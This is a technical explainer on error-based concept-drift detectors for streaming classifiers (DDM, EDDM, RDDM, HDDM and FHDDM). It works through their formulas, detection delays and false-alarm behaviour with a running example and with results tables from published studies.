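# Classic drift detectors for data streams: how DDM, EDDM, Page-Hinkley, ADWIN and EWMA control charts work and where they fail

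## What an error-based drift detector watches

Concept drift is a change over time in the distribution that generates a stream of inputs and their labels. It is a problem for any classifier that runs on a data stream, which is an open-ended sequence of examples that arrive one after another. A spam filter is one such classifier, and a program that grades a chemical plant's output from sensor readings is another. These classifiers learned their rules from older examples, so when spammers change their wording or the plant replaces a sensor, the rules may stop working without any outward sign. A drift detector is a small statistical procedure that runs beside the classifier and raises an alarm when something seems to have changed.

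*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) calls error-based detectors the most widely studied and applied. They monitor the classifier's mistakes and make no use of the inputs. DDM, EDDM, the Page-Hinkley test, ADWIN and EWMA control charts recur throughout the literature. The oldest goes back to a 1954 test and the newest dates from 2012, and researchers still run them alongside newer detectors in 2026 benchmarks.

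### From predictions to an error stream

An error-based detector receives only a sequence of 0s and 1s called the error stream. In the spam filter example, the filter predicts "spam" or "not spam" for each message, and the user later supplies the true label by moving the message out of the junk folder or leaving it there. The message's entry in the error stream is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right.

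*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (Ross, Adams and colleagues, 2012) treats each entry as a Bernoulli trial, the toss of a biased coin that comes up 1 with probability p, where p is the classifier's current error rate. Detecting drift then means detecting a rise in p that is too large to be chance. Because the detector needs only the 0s and 1s, it works with any classifier, such as a decision tree or a neural network. The monitored classifier is usually called the base learner.

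The base learner normally keeps learning as it runs. In prequential evaluation, each example tests the model before training it, so every entry in the error stream comes from an example the model had not yet trained on.

*Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) uses learning theory to explain why a rise in errors suggests drift. While the distribution is stationary (unchanging over time), a learner's error rate should fall as it receives more examples, approaching the lowest rate any classifier could reach on that problem. If the error rate rises significantly instead, the distribution has probably changed. This argument covers only increases in error, and Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, argue that a detector should ignore improvements because only worse performance calls for action. They also describe the learner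 as a measuring instrument. Two different base learners on the same stream produce different error streams, so the same detector may raise an alarm on one and not on the other.

### What can change, and how fast

In real drift, the relation between input and label changes, so the same input now has a different correct label. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a reader who filters property news while looking for a home. Once the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, articles on holiday homes become relevant and articles on ordinary houses stop being relevant, though the articles themselves are much the same as before.

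In virtual drift, only the distribution of the inputs changes. Khan and Sadaoui give the example of a weather model that is trained on autumn data and then receives winter data, while the relationship between the readings and the weather stays the same.

An error stream does not separate real drift from virtual drift. Under virtual drift, errors may rise because the new inputs come from a region where the classifier had few training examples, or they may stay level, as Oda (2026) points out in *What Changed?*. The effect also depends on the type of model. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) shows that virtual drift alone never requires a new model for nearest-neighbour methods or decision trees, but can for linear regression and support vector machines. With a linear model, the line that fits best in one region is seldom the best in another.

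Retraining when only the inputs have shifted can waste money if labels are expensive. On an artificial stream with this kind of shift, Oda found that retraining after the alarm used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 0.894 to 0.896. On a stream where the rule linking inputs to labels changed, retraining raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862.

*Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (2024) proves that real drift can also leave the error rate unchanged. Suppose a classifier is wrong about group A, which makes up 10% of inputs, and right about everything else. The labels then change so that it is right about group A and wrong about an equally large group B. The error rate is still 10%, although the rule has changed. Ross and colleagues call such cases very rare and set them aside because accuracy does not suffer. That reasoning is fair when all mistakes are equally serious,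 but poor if, for example, a fraud check has stopped missing small payments and started missing large ones.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that corrupted inputs and real drift can produce similar signals in a detector that monitors the error rate. An alarm therefore indicates only that the classifier's error rate seems to have risen.

Drift also differs in pace. In abrupt drift the new concept replaces the old one at once, as when a plant swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration. Gradual drift happens over a transition period. The property reader, for example, may go back and forth between houses and holiday homes for some weeks before settling on the new interest. In recurring drift an earlier concept returns, as fashions do. Many researchers add incremental drift, which passes through intermediate states (a sensor that slowly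 wears out), though some count it as a variant of gradual drift.

### Delay against false alarms

After every example the detector either raises an alarm or waits. Suppose that a classifier normally errs on 10% of its predictions and that the last 20 contain four errors. Even if the error rate is still 10%, 20 predictions will contain four or more errors about 13% of the time. If the last 100 contain 20 errors, chance is a much less likely explanation, because at 10% a run of 100 has 20 or more errors only about once in 500 tries. Waiting therefore gives stronger evidence, but the classifier makes extra mistakes in the meantime if a change has occurred. The number of examples between a change and the alarm for it is the detection delay, and an alarm when nothing has changed is a false alarm. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift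 Detection Methods*, say that the right balance between the two depends on the application. For example, a weekly false alarm may be tolerable for a bank but too much work for a small team.

Those percentages hold for one planned test, but a detector tests after every example, and each test is another chance of a false positive. The same problem arises in clinical trials. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes McPherson's demonstration that testing accumulating data ten times, each time with a nominal 5% risk of a false positive, raises the overall risk to nearly 20%. Ten independent tests would give 40%, but the risk is lower here because each test reuses the data from the one before. A trial can keep the overall risk at 5% by planning the number of tests and using a stricter threshold for each, which is 1.07%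 for ten tests.

The usual corrections for multiple testing are hard to apply to a stream because the tests are highly dependent on one another and their number can't be fixed in advance (*Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, 2026). A correction that ignores the dependence sets the threshold too high and lengthens the detection delay.

Designers therefore tend to ask how often false alarms occur. The standard measure is ARL0, the average run length without change, which is the mean number of examples between false alarms when the stream is stationary. The statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a control chart, a factory inspection tool that signals when a measurement lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. In a normal distribution 0.27% of points lie that far out, so the chart gives a false alarm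 every 371 points on average. That rate is tolerable in a factory that takes a few samples a day, but on a stream of 100,000 examples it would mean about 270 false alarms. Extra rules that make the chart more sensitive to slow changes cut the interval to about 92 points.

An alarm is hard to interpret without knowing the detector's ARL0. Ross and colleagues give the example of a detector that raises five alarms in 500 observations. If its ARL0 is 100, a stream with no drift would produce about five alarms on average. If its ARL0 is 5,000, such a stream would produce only about 0.1, so the five alarms probably reflect real drift.

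*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) notes that ARL0 constrains only a mean, so many false alarms can still come early. A detector that raised its first false alarm after 50 examples in half of all runs, and after 1,950 in the other half, would have an average of 1,000 but would be a nuisance in half of its runs.

Ross and colleagues compared the accuracy of their detector's linear classifier at ARL0 settings of 100 and 600, using short artificial streams whose two classes swap places halfway through. When the swap came after 50 examples, accuracy was 0.79 with the more sensitive setting of 100 and 0.77 with 600. When it came after 200, accuracy was 0.89 with 100 and 0.90 with 600, because false alarms had more time to harm the classifier before the real change. The gaps are small and the streams had at most 400 examples,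 but the direction is what one would expect.

### Warn, store, alarm, retrain, restart

A false alarm does damage because of what usually follows an alarm. Gama and colleagues set out the cycle in the 2004 paper, and much later work keeps to it:

1. The detector has two thresholds. When its statistic crosses the lower one, the warning level, the system begins to store incoming examples.
2. If the statistic falls back below the warning level, the warning was false. The system discards the stored examples and keeps the old model.
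3. If the statistic goes on to cross the upper threshold, the detector raises an alarm.
4. The system drops the old model and trains a new one on the examples stored since the warning.
5. The detector clears its own statistics and starts afresh. This is the reset.

Suppose the warning comes at example 1,150 and the alarm at example 1,300. The new model then starts with about 150 examples, most of which should belong to the new concept. Without a warning level, a system would have to start with no examples or guess how many recent ones to use. Some systems retrain on a fixed number of recent examples, as in the general scheme that Khan and Sadaoui describe.

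Setting the warning level takes judgement. If it is too low, the store fills with examples of the old concept, and if it is too high, the new model has few examples to learn from. Ross and colleagues suggest a high level when large changes are expected, since the alarm follows those quickly, and a low level when small ones are expected.

After a false alarm, the system goes through the same steps and discards a good model. Accuracy drops until the replacement catches up. The detector has also cleared its statistics, so it must estimate the normal error rate again from a few examples. Retraining can also be the wrong response to a true alarm. If the cause was a broken data feed, the new model learns from faulty data. Sadeghian and colleagues remark that drift research mostly assumes the response is retraining, whereas people who run these systems also alert a colleague and wait, or go back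 to an earlier version of the model.

### Three families

The five detectors differ mainly in what they compare the recent errors with.

- Control charts go back to Walter Shewhart's work in the 1920s. The chart has a centre line for the normal level of some quantity and a limit beyond which a point calls for an investigation. DDM (Drift Detection Method), EDDM (Early Drift Detection Method) and EWMA charts (for exponentially weighted moving average) apply the idea to a classifier's errors. EDDM charts the distance between errors and the other two chart the error rate.
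- Cumulative sums add up small excesses over the normal level. A modest rise that would never stand out in a single point can still push the sum over a threshold if it lasts. Page-Hinkley belongs here.
- Adaptive windows hold a stretch of recent results, compare its older part with its newer part, and drop the older part when the two averages differ too much. This is the method of ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which therefore needs no separate reset.

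The first two families store only a few numbers, however long the stream. ADWIN needs more memory, but according to the survey by Gama and colleagues, the amount grows only logarithmically with the window's length.

All five detectors assume that each label arrives before the next prediction, an assumption that Ross and colleagues describe as usual in the literature. They also assume that errors are independent, so that one wrong prediction makes the next neither more nor less likely to be wrong. This lets a designer calculate how much the error rate should vary by chance. Finally, they assume that the error rate stays constant, or falls as the classifier learns, until the change. Real streams often violate these assumptions, and Cerqueira and colleagues consider error monitoring impractical where labels take long to arrive.

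### A running example

This report uses one simple example for all five detectors. A classifier gets 10% of its first n predictions wrong, where n is either 1,000 or 100,000. Its error rate then jumps to 20% and stays there.

The number of predictions before the change, n, matters because an average that includes them all moves more slowly when there are more of them. With n = 1,000, the classifier has made 100 errors by the time of the change and 120 after another 100 predictions, so its overall error rate rises from 10% to 10.9%. With n = 100,000, another 100 predictions bring the total to 10,020 errors in 100,100 predictions, an overall rate of 10.01%. The overall rate reaches 11% 111 predictions after the change in the first case and 11,111 predictions after it in the second.

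These calculations replace the random errors with their average rate, so 100 predictions at a 20% error rate contain exactly 20 errors, and the delay can be worked out by hand. In an actual stream the count would vary, mostly between 12 and 28, and the alarm could come well before or well after the calculated moment. The calculations also leave out unlucky runs of errors, so they can't show how often false alarms occur. That requires ARL0, which usually comes from a simulation.

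## DDM: comparing the error rate with its lowest past value

DDM, the simplest of the five detectors, tracks the classifier's overall error rate since the last reset and compares it with the lowest value that rate has reached. Gama and colleagues published it in 2004, and many later detectors modify it to fix its weaknesses.

After the i-th prediction since the reset, DDM goes through these steps:

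1. It computes p_i, the number of errors so far divided by i.
2. It computes s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i). This is the standard deviation that p_i would have if the errors were independent tosses of a coin with a fixed bias.
3. If p_i + s_i is lower than ever before, DDM stores the current pair as p_min and s_min.
4. If p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 s_min, DDM has reached the warning level, and the system starts to store examples.
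5. If p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 s_min, DDM raises the alarm, and retraining and a reset follow.

The formulas treat p_i as roughly normal, which is reasonable only for more than 30 examples, so the test starts after that.

The 2004 paper gives confidence levels of 95% for the warning and 99% for the alarm, which would suit a test that compared p_i alone with the two thresholds. DDM compares p_i + s_i instead, and s_i almost equals s_min just after a new minimum. The error rate therefore has to rise by only about one standard deviation to trigger a warning and two to trigger an alarm. A normal variable lies at least one standard deviation above its mean 16% of the time, so chance alone can easily trigger a warning.

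If errors fall while the stream is stationary, as the learning-theory premise described earlier holds, the lowest past value is a sensible yardstick because it is also the latest one and the best guide to what the classifier can now do. But the theory behind the premise, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, guarantees only that the error is probably below a limit that shrinks as examples accumulate. The observed average need not fall at every step. And if a model stopped learning before it went into service, there is no reason to expect its error rate to fall.

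### The delay grows with the square root of the quiet period

Take the running example, with its jump from 10% to 20% errors. With n = 1,000, the stored values at the moment of the change are p_min = 0.1 and s_min = √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000) = 0.00949. The alarm line is 0.1 + 3 × 0.00949 = 0.12846. After k more predictions the classifier has made 100 + 0.2k errors, so p_i = 0.1 + 0.1k/(1,000 + k). Trying values of k until p_i + s_i reaches the line gives these results:

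| | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| s_min | 0.00949 | 0.00095 |
| Alarm line | 0.12846 | 0.10285 |
| Warning, examples after the change | 106 | 959 |
| Alarm, examples after the change | 239 | 1,936 |
| p_i at the alarm | 0.11929 | 0.10190 |
| s_i at the alarm | 0.00921 | 0.00095 |

A rough formula explains the pattern. The alarm needs p_i to rise by about 2 s_min, which is 2√(p0(1 − p0)/n), where p0 is the old error rate. If p1 is the new rate, k predictions raise the average by about (p1 − p0)k/n. Setting the two equal gives

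k ≈ 2√(p0(1 − p0)n)/(p1 − p0).

For the running example, this comes to 190 and 1,897. Both are a little low because the true divisor is n + k, not n. A quiet period 100 times as long makes the delay about ten times as long.

In the long case, the first 200 predictions after the change contain 40 errors where 20 would be normal, which would almost never happen by chance. DDM uses this evidence poorly. It averages those 40 errors with 100,000 older results, so it takes another 1,700 examples to signal drift. The warning level partly makes up for this delay, since the new model then starts with nearly 980 stored examples, all from the new concept.

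DDM detects smaller rises more slowly or not at all. If the error rate goes from 10% to 12% after 100,000 examples, the alarm takes about 10,700 more. If the rise comes after only 1,000 examples, the alarm never sounds if errors occur at the expected rate. The sum p_i + s_i crosses the warning line after about 1,900 examples, but it peaks near 0.121, below the alarm line of 0.128. The system would then keep storing examples indefinitely for a model that it never trains. A gradual rise adds to the delay because the average absorbs part of the rise as it happens.

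### When luck sets the minimum

The table assumes that p_i + s_i keeps falling until the change, so that the stored minimum is recent. When errors are random, the minimum is often older, mainly because of the early examples.

A classifier with a steady true error rate of 10% has about a 4% chance of making no errors in its first 30 or so predictions. Then p_min, s_min and the warning and alarm lines are all zero, so the next error sets off a false alarm. The rule as printed uses "greater than or equal to", so it would set off the alarm even without an error. With a 1% error rate, the chance of no errors in the first 30 predictions is 74%, so this problem is most common with very accurate classifiers.

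A less extreme start can also cause a false alarm. Suppose that the first 30 predictions contain one error and the next ten contain none, which happens about 5% of the time. Then p_min = 0.025, s_min = 0.0247 and the alarm line is 0.099. This is below the classifier's true error rate, so DDM will eventually raise an alarm. If the next 90 predictions contain nine errors, which is the normal rate, the total is 10 errors in 130 predictions, p_i + s_i is 0.1003 and DDM raises the alarm. These two kinds of start together lead to a false alarm in about one run in eleven.

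Later in the stream, DDM averages the error rate over more examples, so a lucky run of correct predictions changes it less and false alarms become rarer. But each false alarm resets the detector, returning it to the early stage where false alarms are most likely.

Milder early luck delays detection instead. About one time in seven, a 10% classifier makes 15 errors or fewer in its first 200 predictions. With 15, p_min is 0.075, s_min is 0.0186 and the alarm line is 0.131. That line is too high to cause false alarms, but it also stops moving, because p_i + s_i would have to fall below 0.094 to replace the minimum, and this becomes very unlikely as the average settles back towards 10%. If the error rate then jumps to 20% after 100,000 examples, the alarm comes about 42,800 examples later. The figure of 1,936 is therefore optimistic for a classifier with a constant error rate. With n = 1,000,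 the same luck only raises the delay from 239 to 278.

DDM can also be slow to detect drift when the learner has been improving. The average error rate falls and the minimum stays up to date, as DDM assumes, but the average still includes the learner's early mistakes. Suppose the learner errs on 40% of its first 200 predictions and on 10% of the next 800. Its overall error rate is then 16%, although its current rate is 10%. If the current rate jumps to 20%, the average can rise by at most four percentage points, and the alarm takes about 2,340 examples if errors arrive at the expected rate. It would take 239 if the error rate had been 10% from the start.

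### What the 2004 tests showed

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial streams with 1,000 examples per concept. They ran it with a perceptron (a simple linear classifier), a neural network and a decision tree. The table gives the final model's error rate in percent, without DDM and then with it.

| Stream | Perceptron | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAGGER | 4.8 → 2.9 | 35.1 → 0.2 | 26.5 → 1.6 |
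| SINE1 | 12.6 → 11.5 | 48.9 → 1.9 | 49.0 → 8.1 |
| SINIRREL1 | 15.9 → 13.9 | 47.9 → 6.8 | 48.3 → 8.8 |
| SINE2 | 27.1 → 26.2 | 49.2 → 11.8 | 47.7 → 10.0 |
| SINIRREL2 | 28.1 → 28.1 | 47.7 → 5.9 | 48.5 → 8.4 |
| MIXED | 10.0 → 11.1 | 24.0 → 6.5 | 49.1 → 46.5 |
| GAUSS | 38.4 → 38.6 | 39.5 → 15.0 | 38.0 → 14.4 |
| CIRCLES | 41.0 → 41.3 | 23.3 → 22.5 | 20.5 → 10.9 |

DDM greatly reduced the error of the neural network and the decision tree on most streams. In SINE1, each example is a point in a square, and its class depends on whether the point lies below a sine curve. When the drift occurs, the two classes swap, so a model that learns from both concepts receives contradictory labels for the same points. The neural network's error rate was 49% without DDM, which is no better than guessing, and fell to 1.9% when DDM removed the old examples.

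The perceptron gained little and sometimes lost. In GAUSS and CIRCLES, a straight line separates the classes badly no matter which examples the model trains on, so retraining at the right time helps little. The decision tree's result on MIXED (49.1% to 46.5%) is odder, and the paper doesn't explain it.

These were easy conditions for the detector. In six of the eight streams the labels reverse, so a classifier with a 10% error rate goes to 90% at once. On the expected path, DDM raises the alarm for such a change 24 examples after a quiet period of 1,000. Because no concept lasts longer than 1,000 examples, the experiments could not reveal that the delay grows with the quiet period. In the long version of the running example, DDM needs 1,936 examples to raise the alarm, almost twice the length of the longest concept in the 2004 streams.

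Gama and colleagues also used 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market of New South Wales, from May 1996 to December 1998. The task was to predict whether the price was above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. They held out the last day, and in a second test the last week, and trained a decision tree on what came before:

| Training data | Error, last day | Error, last week |
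|---|---|---|
| Everything before the test | 0.187 | 0.235 |
| The last year | 0.125 | 0.247 |
| Examples chosen by DDM | 0.104 | 0.199 |
| "Lower bound" | 0.104 | 0.190 |

The paper calls DDM's closeness to the lower bound an excellent indicator of its performance. To find that bound, the researchers dropped the oldest week of training data about 130 times and kept the training set that did best on the test data. They acknowledge that nobody could do this in practice. The result also may not be a true lower bound, because a training set they did not try could have done better.

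The test sets are also small. A day has 48 records, so an error of 0.104 means five wrong predictions, and the 0.125 of the tree trained on the last year means six. The advantage over that simple rule is therefore one prediction. The last week has 336 records, and the error rates there correspond to 67 wrong predictions with DDM and 79 with all the data. This is better evidence, but it comes from a single week. The electricity data have other flaws as a benchmark, which also affect many later papers.

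Lastly, the researchers ran DDM with a decision tree on ADULT, a census dataset collected at one point in time, so the concept should be stable. DDM never raised an alarm, which they took as evidence that it is robust to false alarms, though this test covers only one dataset and one learner. Later results are mixed. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) counts DDM among the detectors with the fewest false alerts on streams without drift, while Oda saw it raise alarms on 80% of stationary runs.

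### RDDM discards old results

The obvious way to reduce the square-root delay is to shorten DDM's memory. RDDM (Reactive Drift Detection Method), introduced by Barros, Cabral and colleagues (2017) in *RDDM*, does this. It keeps DDM's statistics but adds two rules, which Barros, Santos and Barddal (2022) describe in *Evaluating k-NN in the Classification of Data Streams with Concept Drift*. When a concept has lasted very long, RDDM drops the oldest results and recalculates p_i, p_min and s_min from the recent ones. When a warning has lasted too long, it declares a drift without waiting for the alarm line to be reached.

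Haug (2022) lists RDDM's default settings in *module change_detection.tornado.rddm*, the documentation of a Python version. After 40,000 examples of one concept, RDDM recalculates its statistics from the latest 7,000. A warning may last at most 1,400 examples. The multipliers of s_min are 1.773 for the warning and 2.258 for the alarm, compared with DDM's 2 and 3, and testing starts after 129 examples instead of 30.

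In a long quiet period the average then covers between 7,000 and 40,000 results. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 20%, the delay on the expected path is about 330 to 770 examples, compared with 1,936 for DDM when the jump comes after 100,000 examples. Part of this reduction comes from discarding old results and the rest from the lower alarm line. With DDM's multiplier of 3, the same discarding policy would give a delay of about 540 to 1,240 examples. The warning limit handles the rise from 10% to 12%, which leaves DDM in the warning zone forever. The later start makes an error-free opening run much less likely, and recalculating removes a minimum set by early luck.

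RDDM raises slightly more false alarms than DDM, according to Barros, Santos and Barddal. It uses more memory because it has to keep the latest 7,000 results to recalculate, whereas DDM keeps only a few numbers. It is also harder to set up, with six parameters to choose.

### HDDM and FHDDM use Hoeffding's inequality

Other researchers replaced DDM's standard deviations with a bound from Hoeffding's inequality. For any n independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds its expected value by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). If a designer accepts an error probability of δ, the average must exceed its expected value by ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) before it counts as evidence of change. The bound needs no normal approximation, so it holds for small samples too.

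Frías-Blanco, del Campo-Ávila and colleagues (2015), in *Online and Non-Parametric Drift Detection Methods Based on Hoeffding’s Bounds*, built two detectors on this idea. HDDM_A finds the cut point since the last reset where the average error plus its Hoeffding margin was lowest. It then compares the average up to the cut with the average over all results since the reset, which in effect compares the results before the cut with those after it. With n results before the cut and k after, the averages of the two groups must differ by at least √((1/n + 1/k) ln(1/δ)/2) to signal drift.

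The cut removes the square-root growth. With δ = 0.001, the default for an alarm in scikit-multiflow's `skmultiflow.drift_detection.HDDM_A`, and a test for increases only, a gap of 0.1 in the running example is enough for an alarm after about 530 examples when n = 1,000 and after about 350 when n = 100,000. A longer stable period now shortens the delay because it gives a more precise estimate of the old error rate. A lucky early stretch also seldom remains the minimum. For a classifier with a 10% error rate, the Hoeffding margin is about six times as wide as s_i, so the sum of average and margin keeps falling as examples arrive.

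The wide margin also delays detection. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any values between 0 and 1, including the tosses of a fair coin, which vary far more than the errors of a classifier that is right 90% of the time. HDDM_A therefore requires more evidence than necessary, and after a short quiet period it is slower than DDM (530 examples against 239). The proof of its guarantee, in Frías-Blanco, del Campo-Ávila and colleagues, *Supplemental Material for “Online and Non-parametric Drift Detection Methods”*, bounds the probability of a false detection in only one comparison, while the detector makes a comparison after every example and picks its cut by looking at the data.

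The other version, HDDM_W, gives recent results more weight. Its designers recommend it for gradual changes and HDDM_A for abrupt ones.

*Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Method for Evolving Data Streams* (Pesaranghader and Viktor, 2016) presents FHDDM, which keeps DDM's comparison with the best past value but applies it to a sliding window of the latest n predictions. FHDDM computes the share of correct predictions in the window and stores the highest share so far. It signals drift when the current share falls below the highest by at least √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Predictions older than the window don't affect the current share, however long the quiet period before a drift.

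The user has to choose the window size and δ. In *A Reservoir of Adaptive Algorithms for Online Learning from Evolving Data Streams* (2018), Pesaranghader measured the effect of both on a SINE1 stream with four drifts. At δ = 0.000001, lengthening the window from 25 to 500 examples raised the mean delay from 41 examples to 75. With a window of 25, lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.000001 raised the delay from 25 to 41 but cut false alarms from 3.66 per run to zero. A δ of 0.01 evidently does not mean a 1% risk of a false alarm per stream. The highest average among thousands of windows is high partly by chance, and the inequality does not cover an average picked for being high.

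The same thesis compares the detectors directly. These are its results for a decision tree on SINE1, averaged over 100 runs with four abrupt drifts each:

| Detector | Mean delay | False alarms per run | Drifts missed, of 4 | Memory (bytes) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 163 | 3.30 | 0.64 | 136 | 86.06 |
| RDDM | 94 | 4.72 | 0 | 7,224 | 86.79 |
| HDDM_A | 58 | 0.71 | 0 | 160 | 87.01 |
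| HDDM_W | 36 | 0.46 | 0 | 160 | 87.07 |
| FHDDM, window 25 | 41 | 0.10 | 0 | 232 | 87.07 |
| FHDDM, window 100 | 48 | 0.43 | 0 | 528 | 87.05 |

As its designers say, RDDM detects drifts sooner than DDM and misses none, but it raises more false alarms. HDDM_W beats HDDM_A here, contrary to the recommendation to use HDDM_A for abrupt drifts. Accuracy differs by only about one percentage point between the best and worst detectors. The differences were larger with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, which reached 82.4% accuracy with DDM and 86.1% with FHDDM's short window.

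The comparison favours FHDDM in some ways, because Pesaranghader designed it and set its window and δ after preliminary runs on benchmark streams, while the other detectors kept their default settings. An alarm more than 250 examples after the drift counted as a miss, and the mean delays appear to count each miss as 250, so DDM's true mean delay is probably longer than 163 examples. In 2026, Khan and Sadaoui tested RDDM and FHDDM with a decision tree on other abrupt streams. They ranked RDDM lowest of the control-chart detectors, but their test did not include DDM.

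SINE1 also reverses its labels at each drift, as it did in 2004, and FHDDM's settings suit a change of that size. With δ = 0.000001, an alarm requires accuracy to drop by 26 percentage points for a window of 100 and by 53 for a window of 25. In the running example accuracy falls by ten points, from 90% to 80%, so on the expected path neither window produces an alarm. A real stream might still trigger one if an unusually good window before the change sets a high maximum and an unusually bad one follows. To detect the change reliably at that δ, FHDDM would need a window of at least 691 examples, and its delay would grow accordingly.

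## EDDM: measuring the distance between errors

EDDM was designed to catch the slow changes that DDM detects late. Manuel Baena-García and colleagues published it in 2006, two years after DDM, and kept DDM's cycle of warning, alarm and reset. EDDM tracks the distance between errors instead of the error rate. This distance is the number of examples from one wrong prediction to the next. If a classifier errs on predictions 4, 15 and 21, the distances between these errors are 11 and 6.

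A correct prediction changes nothing except the count. At each error, EDDM goes through these steps:

1. It computes the distance from the previous error and updates p', the mean of all distances since the last reset, and s', their standard deviation.
2. It computes p' + 2s'. If this is higher than ever before, EDDM stores it as the maximum.
3. It divides the current p' + 2s' by the stored maximum.
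4. If the ratio is below 0.95, EDDM has reached the warning level.
5. If the ratio is below 0.90, EDDM raises the alarm, and retraining and a reset follow.

The two tests start only after 30 errors.

The documentation for Menelaus, a Python library of drift detectors, describes p' + 2s' as an approximation of the 95th percentile of the distances. This is accurate for the running example, in which a classifier errs independently on 10% of its predictions. The distances then follow a geometric distribution, where a distance of k has probability 0.9^(k−1) × 0.1. The mean is 1/0.1 = 10 and the standard deviation is √0.9/0.1 = 9.49, so p' + 2s' is 28.97. About 5% of distances are longer than this.

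The maximum serves the same purpose as DDM's lowest past error rate. According to *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), EDDM's designers relied on the same learning theory as DDM's, and so expected errors to move further apart while the distribution is stationary. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) accordingly describes the maximum as marking the moment when the model best represents the current concept.

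### Why EDDM can be earlier than DDM, and when it is later

The mean distance between errors contains almost no information that the error rate lacks. If a classifier makes 100 errors in 1,000 predictions and the last prediction is one of them, the mean distance is 10 regardless of where the other errors fall. So p' is 1 divided by DDM's p_i, and any advantage EDDM has over DDM must come from s' or the thresholds.

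Most of the difference between DDM and EDDM comes from their thresholds. DDM raises its alarm when the error rate rises by about two standard deviations, an amount that shrinks as examples accumulate. EDDM always requires a 10% fall in its statistic, however many errors it has counted. The table compares the two on the expected path when the error rate jumps from 10% to 20%. For EDDM, the calculation replaces the mean and variance of the distances with their expected values.

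| | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| EDDM warning, examples after the change | 83 | 8,260 |
| EDDM alarm, examples after the change | 186 | 18,600 |
| Overall error rate at EDDM's alarm | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| DDM alarm, examples after the change | 239 | 1,936 |
| Overall error rate at DDM's alarm | 11.9% | 10.2% |

EDDM raises the alarm when 27% of the distances since the reset come from the new concept. Its delay is therefore proportional to the length n of the quiet period, about 0.19n for this change, while DDM's delay grows with the square root of n. The two detectors are equally fast when n is about 1,500. EDDM is slower for longer quiet periods, and at n = 100,000 it takes nearly ten times as long as DDM.

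Including s' slows EDDM down because, after the change, the record mixes long and short distances, which keeps the standard deviation high while the mean falls. With n = 1,000, a detector that applied the same 10% rule to p' alone would raise the alarm after 125 examples instead of 186.

EDDM was designed to detect gradual drift better than DDM while still performing well on abrupt drift, according to the documentation of scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.EDDM*. Suppose that the error rate climbs evenly from 10% to 20% over 1,000 examples. If the climb follows a quiet period of 1,000 examples, EDDM raises the alarm about 645 examples after the climb starts and DDM about 875. If the quiet period lasts 100,000 examples, EDDM takes about 19,100 examples from the start of the climb and DDM about 2,450.

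Small rises follow the same pattern. When the error rate goes from 10% to 12% after 1,000 examples, EDDM raises the alarm after about 1,300 more, whereas DDM never does. If the same rise comes after 100,000 examples, EDDM takes about 130,000 more and DDM takes 10,700. If the rate rises to only 11% or less, EDDM never raises the alarm on the expected path.

DDM detects a very large change faster than EDDM, even after a short stable period. If the labels reverse after 1,000 examples and the error rate rises from 10% to 90%, DDM detects the change after 24 examples and EDDM after about 35.

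This roughly matches the advice in the literature. Khan and Sadaoui recommend EDDM for changes that happen gradually at a moderate pace and DDM for sudden ones. *Survey on Concept Drift*, by Knotek and Pereira, describes a 2007 comparison by Nishida and Yamauchi on five artificial datasets. Nishida and Yamauchi's own detector, STEPD, which tests recent accuracy against overall accuracy, did best on abrupt changes. On gradual changes, STEPD was about level with EDDM, and DDM was too slow. The calculations above don't account for false alarms, but they suggest that such a result depends on short concepts.

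### Thirty errors are too few

If p' and s' take their expected values, p' + 2s' stays at 28.97 until the error rate changes. In a real stream, its fluctuations are large compared with the 10% drop that EDDM treats as drift.

The size of the wandering follows from the shape of the distribution. The geometric distribution with a 10% error rate is very close to an exponential one, which has many short values and a long tail. Let σ be the standard deviation of the distances and N the number of errors so far. For large N, three quantities matter:

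- The variance of the mean p' is σ²/N.
- The variance of s' is (κ − 1)σ²/(4N), where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. For an exponential distribution κ is 9, so this comes to 2σ²/N. For a normal distribution κ is 3 and the variance is only a quarter as large.
- The covariance of p' and s' is the skewness times σ²/(2N). The skewness of an exponential distribution is 2, which gives σ²/N. The two estimates tend to be too high together, because a single very long distance raises both.

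The variance of p' + 2s' is Var(p') + 4Var(s') + 4Cov(p', s') = 13σ²/N, so its standard deviation is about 3.6σ/√N. With σ = 9.49 and N = 30, this is 6.2, or 22% of 28.97. A 10% fall is therefore less than half a standard error when EDDM starts testing.

| Errors counted | Examples at a 10% error rate | Standard error of p' + 2s' |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 | 22% |
| 140 | 1,400 | 10% |
| 560 | 5,600 | 5% |
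| 1,250 | 12,500 | 3.3% |

A 10% fall amounts to one standard error after 140 errors, two after 560 and three after 1,250. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 20% after 12,500 examples, or about 1,250 errors, EDDM needs about 2,300 more examples to detect the change and DDM needs about 710. EDDM is faster only when the stable period before the jump is shorter than about 1,500 examples, and its threshold is then no wider than one standard error.

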